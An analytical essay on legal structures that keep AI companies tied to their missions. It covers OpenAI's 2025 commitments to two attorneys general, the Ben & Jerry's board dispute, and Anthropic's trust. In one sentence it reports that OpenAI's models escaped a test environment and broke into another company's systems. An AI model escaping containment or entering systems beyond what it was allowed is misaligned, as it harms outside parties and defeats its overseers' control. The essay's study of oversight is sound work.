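OpenAI made about 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, recorded in a memorandum of understanding with California and a largely matching Statement of No Objection from Delaware. The most important one restores the mission's old priority over investor returns, but only on "safety and security issues". The memorandum (California Department of Justice, 2025) requires the PBC's certificate to make directors consider only the mission on those issues. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

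The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC effectively gives the committee the right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even when the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC, but he can attend all PBC board meetings and receives the same materials as its directors.

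Only the Foundation holds the PBC's Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and a right to remove them. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval for any sale of the company or its material assets, any new stock that votes on directors (with an exception for some acquisitions), and any change to the article of the certificate that contains the mission and the safety rule.

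The Foundation's right to remove directors is not exclusive. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points to a term in the certificate that lets stockholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though the other stockholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation's 26 percent stake makes it difficult to remove a director without its support, because about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to be in favour. That protection weakens as OpenAI issues new stock, and a funding round in March 2026 may have reduced the Foundation's stake to about 22 percent.

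The Foundation can also give up its Class N shares, which would end the special rights. The memorandum leaves that decision to the Foundation's board. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to changes that would reduce those rights, alter the mission or transfer control of the company. The attorney general may hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The notice period gives the state time to go to court but no power to veto the changes.

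Other terms help the states check on OpenAI. The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet California's lawyers every quarter. A majority of its directors must be independent, although the PBC's board itself decides who qualifies. The PBC must also give the Foundation, free of charge, whatever staff and technology it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides.

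The attorneys general described the result more broadly than the terms support. The Delaware Department of Justice announced that the commitments would ensure the "ongoing primacy" of the mission throughout the OpenAI enterprise. Bonta came closer to the terms when he promised that "safety will be prioritized" in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Outside safety and security, the PBC's directors balance the mission against other interests, as the directors of any PBC do.

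### From priority in everything to priority in one field

| | OpenAI Global, LLC | OpenAI Group PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the priority | Any conflict between the mission and profit | Safety and security issues |
| Who owes the duty | "The Company"; possibly its manager | The PBC's directors |
| Where it is written | A private operating agreement | A public certificate of incorporation, backed by the terms agreed with two states |
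| Who can amend it | Unknown; the agreement's amendment rules are not public | The PBC's board and stockholders, with the Foundation's written approval |
| Who can enforce it | The nonprofit, through the manager; members, by suing; attorneys general, through the nonprofit's directors | The Foundation, through its committee and its power over directors; stockholders, by suing; attorneys general, through the Foundation's directors and the 2025 terms |

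On the matters it covers, the new priority is better drafted than the old one. Unlike the LLC notices, it names the people who must follow it. It also states what they may not consider, so a director who wrote in the minutes that a safety test was too costly for stockholders would have broken it. The rule is in OpenAI's certificate, which anyone can read. OpenAI could delete it if the Foundation agreed, but California would still have the memorandum, which neither party can end alone.

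The drawback is that, outside that field, the new certificate does not rank the mission above investor returns as the old agreement did. In the hospital example, the mission no longer takes priority over the $1 billion. The same is true in decisions about prices, advertising, acquisitions and which customers to serve.

This brings back a problem that the mission-priority clause was supposed to solve. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board, where they must balance the mission against stockholders' interests, but as Foundation directors they owe their loyalty to the mission. If they refuse to help the hospitals while acting as the PBC's board, the Foundation's board is supposed to consider whether that was a reason to replace them. The memorandum addresses this with annual training on the two sets of duties, which the PBC's own compliance chief provides together with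 outside lawyers.

The Charter survives in a weaker form. The attorneys general made the PBC adopt it as its principles for carrying out the mission, including the promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI. Not For Private Gain noted, however, that this promise is not in the certificate and so does not legally bind the PBC. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology also no longer exclude AGI, which OpenAI had reserved for the nonprofit to govern.

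The cap on investors' returns is gone too. The Foundation gave up its right to everything above the cap in exchange for its larger stake and a warrant, which is a right to acquire more shares later. The warrant pays off only if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Outsiders can't tell whether the trade was fair, because OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers or the details of the old caps. The warrant could also influence the safety committee, since its members sit on the board of the Foundation, which gains if the company grows quickly.

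### What counts as a safety question

The new priority applies only after someone has decided that an issue concerns safety or security, and the memorandum defines neither term. The rule does cover everything the committee's members do in that role, so the committee can probably extend it to a disputed matter by taking that matter up. The committee's authority comes from a September 2024 resolution that OpenAI has not published, and the quoted part covers only "model development and deployment".

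The earlier example of a model that can help people attack electricity grids is an easy case. Whether to release it is plainly a safety question, and the directors are not allowed to count the $1 billion in profit as a benefit to stockholders. If they decide to release it anyway, the committee can stop them.

Suppose instead that the board moves $200 million from safety research to a new data centre. The directors could treat this as a budget decision and balance the mission against returns. A year later, the safety staff might miss a danger in a particular model because they had too few people to look for it. Decisions about that model would clearly concern safety, but the directors would have made the more important decision, to cut the safety budget, long before.

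Lobbying is another unclear case. A company might oppose a safety law because complying would be expensive, and Not For Private Gain calls it regrettable that the terms do not expressly cover such decisions. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon is also unclear, because selling to a new customer is ordinary business, but the customer may use the model unsafely.

On a question that clearly concerns safety, directors are not allowed to weigh profit for the stockholders' sake, but the new wording does not rule out the managers' old arguments about needing revenue and staying ahead of careless rivals. The coalition suggested that the attorneys general require the committee to record its reasons for each important decision at the time. Such records would help distinguish a sincere argument about the mission from a pretext.

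Some critics also say that OpenAI has removed safety from the mission, which would make a rule to consider only the mission less protective than it seems. But the legal text of the mission is in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, which the memorandum left in place, and Delaware describes that mission as including the safe development of AGI. Fortune (2026) found that the nonprofit had changed the mission statement on its tax returns six times in nine filings, and that the 2025 form no longer mentioned safety. That shorter statement is better evidence of how OpenAI wants to present itself than of what its directors must do.

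### The first year

The clearest evidence that the new terms have some effect is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review. He also said that nobody had objected. It is not public which models were delayed or for how long, so it is hard to judge how much the committee's decisions hurt the company.

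In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Two months later, a letter published by Not For Private Gain (2026) argued that the Foundation might not be supervising the PBC as the agreements intended. The letter, written by people from the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, assessed each concession. It found OpenAI clearly compliant on several, such as keeping its headquarters in California, and "potentially noncompliant" on three: the mission-only rule for safety, the duty to give the Foundation enough resources, and the independence of the PBC's directors.

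The evidence on resources is the strongest. The Foundation hired its first full-time staff only in March 2026, nearly five months after the conversion, and the letter found no public sign that any of them worked on overseeing the PBC. The committee's members are part-time directors responsible for a company with thousands of employees. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, but his description leaves out the committee's power to stop a product launch.

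On independence, the letter reported that six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had business ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and two directors who joined in July run banks that are OpenAI customers. These ties do not prove a breach, because the memorandum lets the PBC's board decide whether a relationship compromises a director's judgement.

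The charge that OpenAI broke the mission-only rule is the weakest of the three. The letter relies on security failures during the year, including decisions to continue tests after warning signs. A failure shows that someone made a poor decision, but the rule concerns the reasons for a decision. No public record shows that directors considered stockholders' interests in those decisions, or that they took part in them at all. Its authors acknowledged that they did not know what the committee had been told, and asked OpenAI to explain this in the PBC's first annual report. They also asked OpenAI to disclose how it defines "safety and security" and whether the Foundation's rights will survive a stock market listing.

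Another complaint in the letter was that OpenAI had not yet named a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. The terms gave it until late October to do so. On September 9, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He had led OpenAI's work on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) until 2021. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. The Foundation linked the appointment to its commitments to the attorneys general.

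Christiano is unlikely to be a passive member. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated a 15 percent risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI within three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He was encouraged that the other committee members and OpenAI's leaders were taking the problem seriously. But he has one vote on a board where nine of the 11 directors also serve the PBC. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement for nonprofit control but not its intent.

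The site also describes a kind of conflict of interest that the safety rule does not cover. About two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes. Ordinary corporate law on self-dealing covers such a contract, but it gives the mission no special priority.

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, doubts that legal structure makes much difference. She compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have different structures, and concluded that all of them resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests because AI requires so much capital. The two delays that Kolter described are a partial counterexample. They would be a stronger one if the committee had overruled executives who wanted to release the models, rather than only confirming what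 the safety staff already recommended, but OpenAI has not disclosed which happened.

The California attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced that his office is investigating the July incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The memorandum lets either side take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court but sets no penalty for a breach. If a judge found that the PBC's directors had put stockholders first on a safety question, the state would still have to persuade the judge to order a particular remedy.

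## Contracts that name someone to enforce the mission

California can sue OpenAI over the 2025 terms, but only if its attorney general chooses to. Founders can instead name an enforcer in their company's contracts. Delaware's statutes offer several ways to do this, and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's has had one version since 2000.

### Rights for outsiders

Delaware's LLC statute allows an operating agreement to give rights to anyone, including non-parties, and the limited partnership statute has a similar rule. Suppose the company whose model can help people attack electricity grids had promised not to release any model until a university laboratory certified it. The agreement could give the laboratory the right to see test results and to ask a judge to stop an uncertified release. Because the laboratory would be enforcing its own right, it would not need to own a stake in the company,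 unlike the plaintiff in a derivative suit.

That right would be worth little if the members could delete it the week before a launch. A careful drafter would therefore require the laboratory's consent to any amendment of the relevant terms, which the statute also allows. The requirement would have to cover mergers and conversions too, since either can replace the whole agreement. The agreement should also make the company pay for the lawsuit, because a university has little reason to spend millions of dollars on a case that can't earn it anything.

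Ordinary corporations have had a comparable tool since 2024. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, points to section 122(18) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a corporation promise a stockholder that it will not take certain actions without the consent of a named person or body. An investor who cared about safety could use such a contract to veto product launches. Courts have not yet tested the section's limits. Another stockholder might argue that the directors' fiduciary duties require them to break the contract and pay damages. Damages would be a poor substitute for a veto, because the person enforcing a mission usually loses no money when the contract is broken.

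### Public benefit LLCs and the L3C

A company can also choose a legal form with its own enforcement rule. Delaware has offered the statutory public benefit LLC since 2018 and a limited partnership version since 2019. Managers must balance much the same interests as a PBC's directors. Owners who are together entitled to at least 2 percent of the profits can sue if the managers fail to do so.

The form adds little for a company that already has a mission-priority clause. The clause puts the mission first, while the statute only requires balancing it against other interests. The statute's ownership threshold also prevents small owners from suing, whereas any member of an ordinary LLC can bring a derivative suit. And the right to sue still belongs to owners, who usually profit when managers neglect the mission.

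The statute for the low-profit limited liability company, or L3C, works much like a mission-priority clause. Vermont created the form in 2008. An L3C must significantly further a charitable or educational purpose, and it must be a company its founders would not have formed without that purpose. Making money cannot be a significant purpose, though the company may make a profit. The wording follows federal tax rules on investments that private foundations make mainly for charitable reasons, and supporters hoped it would encourage foundations to invest.

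Few businesses have used the L3C form. Delaware never adopted it, North Carolina abolished its version effective 2014, and counts in the mid-2010s found little more than 1,000 L3Cs nationwide. Courts do not appear to have enforced the rule that mission comes before profit against any manager. An L3C that starts to put profit first usually just loses the label and continues as an ordinary LLC. Illinois treats an L3C's managers as charitable trustees, which puts them under the attorney general's supervision, but other states' L3C laws generally don't give anyone new the power to enforce the mission.

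### The independent board at Ben & Jerry's

To buy Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the British consumer-goods company Unilever agreed to leave the social mission to a board it did not control. As Fried and Reiter describe the agreements, the board had 11 seats. Unilever filled two of them, one with the chief executive. The other nine belonged to independent "Class I" directors, who chose their own successors and could be removed only at the request of a majority of their group.

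The agreements divided authority by subject. Unilever controlled finances and operations and appointed the chief executive. The Ben & Jerry's board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way that a majority reasonably found inconsistent with the brand's essential character. It also decided how to divide the company's charitable contributions. Unilever promised not to prevent the board from fulfilling its obligations, and accepted that Ben & Jerry's could ask a court to stop a breach.

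For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disagreements private. The board says that in 2008 it objected to a plan to close a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever kept the plant open. If that is right, the board protected local jobs without suing.

That changed in 2021. In May the board apparently concluded that selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank was inconsistent with the integrity of the brand. In July Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the contract of its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, after 2022. The chief executive added that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, but the board told NBC News that this was not its position.

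Much of the backlash fell on Unilever. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by transferring the rights to sell the ice cream under Hebrew and Arabic names in Israel and the West Bank for as long as he wished. The settlement removed the board's power over those sales, which it had tried to end.

The board sued Unilever over the transfer and settled that December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It later promised $2 million a year to support Palestinian almond farmers. In November 2024 the board sued again over the settlement, accusing Unilever of withholding money and blocking statements about Gaza. The board later added a complaint that Unilever had suppressed criticism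 of Donald Trump. Unilever denied censoring the company.

In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit Class I directors to nine years, counting years they had already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By early 2026 only the owner's two appointees were left.

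| Dispute | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Zinger's suit over his licence, 2022 | Settled in June 2022; he kept the business permanently |
| Unilever investors' suit over the boycott's risks, 2022 | Dismissed |
| The board's suit over the transfer to Zinger, July 2022 | Settled in December 2022 |
| Arbitration over the groups Mittal first chose for donations | Decided for Unilever in March 2024 |
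| The board's suit over censorship, payments and control, November 2024 | Mostly dismissed in August 2026; the rest continues |
| Mittal's defamation suit against Unilever and Magnum | Pending; both companies want it dismissed |
| Magnum's counterclaims against Mittal, September 2026 | Pending |

### An enforcer that could not sue for the company

On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the 2024 lawsuit and part of an eighth. He reasoned that, under the "plain meaning" of the sale agreement, neither the Class I directors nor the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity the company had long funded, had a right to sue on the company's behalf (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*).

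The judge acknowledged that the board's authority over parts of the business was "in tension" with the limits on its directors' power to sue (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*). But the agreement listed all of the board's powers, and suing on the company's behalf was not among them. Ben & Jerry's had a contractual right to seek a court order against its owner, though managers appointed by that owner apparently had the power to decide whether to use it.

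The former directors kept a narrower set of claims. They can challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over the missed payments.

Magnum, now the main defendant, acted before those claims were resolved. Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the Foundation, according to *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). Co-founder Ben Cohen argued that the company had added the directors improperly. A spokesperson replied that the appointments gave the company the governance the merger agreement called for.

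Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry’s Foundation in June 2025, saying that the Foundation's trustees resisted basic oversight. By July 2026 the Foundation was warning that its operations were at risk. Harvey (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* that Magnum responded that it was "firmly committed" to providing the money.

Magnum's counterclaims raise the question of the enforcer's own accountability. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum accuses Mittal of breaching her fiduciary duties, appointing friends to the board and directing about $350,000 from the Foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer called the accusations part of a campaign to intimidate her over her advocacy for Palestinian rights. The lawsuit is continuing, and the court has made no finding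 on these claims.

The drafters could have closed the gap that Castel found by letting the board sue in its own name at the company's expense, and by barring the owner from changing the directors' qualifications without the board's consent. Unilever might have refused those terms or paid less for the company.

### The case against self-appointed guardians

Critics usually expect a mission's guardians to give in to investors, but Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. Guardians who choose their own successors are "agents without principals", and no bonus scheme can properly reward them for pursuing a goal as open-ended as social justice or the benefit of humanity. They may therefore harm both investors and their own mission, a danger Fried and Reiter call "Ben & Jerry's risk".

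The two examples are the 2021 boycott and the 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman. Altman got his job back, and researchers with a reputation for caution, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, later left to found rival companies.

The evidence of harm to investors is mixed. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value in a short period in July 2021, but it also reported disappointing results around that time, so it is unknown how much of the loss the board caused. OpenAI's investors were frightened for a weekend, but the company's valuation rose almost sixfold over the next two years.

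The harm to the mission is clearer at Ben & Jerry's, because the licensee ended up with permanent rights. Even so, it was Unilever that gave him those rights, against the board's wishes. The episode is at least as good an example of guardians with too little power. Fried and Reiter, writing in May 2026, classed the Class I directors as "fully insulated" from their owner. They acknowledged that the new term limits might suggest otherwise, but noted that the directors were contesting them. Castel's ruling three months later makes the label harder to defend. (Fried also disclosed that he had been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.)

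Their strongest point is about mission drift. They argue that the boycott fell outside the company's historical mission, which had centred on matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and broke a requirement to be nonpartisan. The board could answer that the company's articles also include eliminating injustices in "international communities". But nobody negotiating in 2000 expected an ice cream company's directors to fight their owner over the Middle East. OpenAI's mission is even broader, and its directors in 2045 may interpret it in ways its current investors can't predict.

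### From ice cream to AI

Much of the damage at Ben & Jerry's came from a split in authority that OpenAI does not have. The Ben & Jerry's board could speak for the mission but could not direct the staff or the budget, so the company and its board issued different statements. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the PBC's directors and can stop a model's release. If the Foundation misuses that power, it is more likely to make a bad decision than to cause two competing ones.

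Ben & Jerry's also had no nonprofit parent. Its Class I directors owed ordinary duties under Vermont corporate law, and no attorney general supervised them as guardians of a charity's mission. By contrast, two attorneys general supervise OpenAI's Foundation. Their supervision is weak in practice, but it gives someone other than investors a way to challenge guardians who abuse their position.

The missions differ too. The decision about selling ice cream in the West Bank had little to do with the ice cream's safety, whereas a decision to delay an AI model concerns what the model itself might do. If OpenAI's directors hold back a model that can help people attack electricity grids, they may cost investors $1 billion and still leave the public better off. Fried and Reiter accept that AI could threaten humanity in a way that ice cream cannot, and they take no position on whether OpenAI should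 have such guardians. They are warning about the long run, and doubt that OpenAI's current directors will repeat the events of 2023.

The case of one consumer brand therefore suggests that guardians without outside supervision can drift and can badly misjudge their own power. It is weak evidence of how often this will happen at AI companies. Fried and Reiter's sample of fully insulated guardians contains two firms, and the second, OpenAI, is a doubtful match for the first because WilmerHale found that Altman's dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety.

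### Why a guardian may still give way

Weiss is also sceptical, but for nearly the opposite reason. He uses the term "aligned structuring" for arrangements that shift control or profits so that a start-up will put the public interest first. In their favour, he argues that a director with no financial stake has less reason to approve a product that is profitable for the company but harmful to everyone else. He thinks such directors can help where they understand the technology and the company does not depend on any single investor or founder.

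Those conditions are rare, and Weiss uses a numerical example to show what happens without them. Suppose a product would bring society a net benefit of 5, and an added safety feature would raise that to 15. The start-up is short of cash, and its investor threatens to cut off funding unless it releases the product at once. Directors who care only about society will release it without the feature, because society would get nothing if the company closed. Because of the investor's threat, society gets 10 less than it could have, even though the directors had full legal control and acted in good faith.

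An outside enforcer might change that bargain. If the directors cannot release the product without a laboratory's certificate, the investor gains nothing by threatening them and would destroy its own stake by carrying out the threat. But the investor might leave anyway, and society would lose a useful product. Weiss makes a similar objection to directors who would reduce risk at any cost.

Honest guardians can also make mistakes. The founders of a start-up usually know its technology better than any outsider, and Weiss expects that disinterested directors will sometimes block a safe product because they distrust what the founders tell them. Investors may also pay less for shares in a company if someone else can block its sale. OpenAI and Anthropic were famous enough to raise money regardless, but an ordinary start-up might not be.

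Weiss concludes that aligned structuring is "very fragile" and that governments should not treat it as a standard for AI companies. His argument is stronger against relying on these arrangements alone than against having them, because the legal structure in his example fails to help but does not cause the harm.

### Strength and accountability

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. As of April 2026, the Trust had appointed four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic tried to limit the trustees' power in advance. Groups of stockholders that have held a large enough stake for long enough can enforce the Trust's terms. A supermajority of stockholders can also amend the Trust without the trustees' consent, a power that Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch".

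| Design | What makes the enforcer strong | What holds the enforcer to account | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider named in the agreement | Its own right to sue and a veto over amendments | Only what the agreement provides | It may be idle or stubborn, and hard to replace |
| Owners of a public benefit LLC | A statutory right to sue | Their own money is at stake | They usually profit from a breach |
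| Ben & Jerry's board | Authority over mission and brand; choice of successors | Fiduciary duties; since 2025, bylaws set by the owner | No right to sue for the company |
| OpenAI Foundation | It appoints the directors and can halt a release | Charity law and two attorneys general | Most of its directors also run the PBC |
| Anthropic's trust | It appoints a majority of the board | A supermajority of stockholders can end it | Investors may end it to protect profits |

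Fried and Reiter expect stockholders not to use the kill switch when humanity is really at risk, partly because they would fear public criticism. Honest disagreement about the size of the risk is the harder case. Suppose Anthropic's directors delayed a profitable model for a year over a danger that outside experts disputed. Stockholders could sincerely call the trustees unreasonable and remove them. The trustees would know this when choosing directors, as would the directors when considering the delay.

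How much this matters depends on the size of the supermajority, which Anthropic has not disclosed. Its seven founders each held a little under 2 percent of the company in early 2026, or about 13 percent together. If removing the trustees takes more than about 87 percent of the stock, the founders together could have blocked a removal at that time. At a lower threshold, other investors could have overridden both the founders and the trustees.
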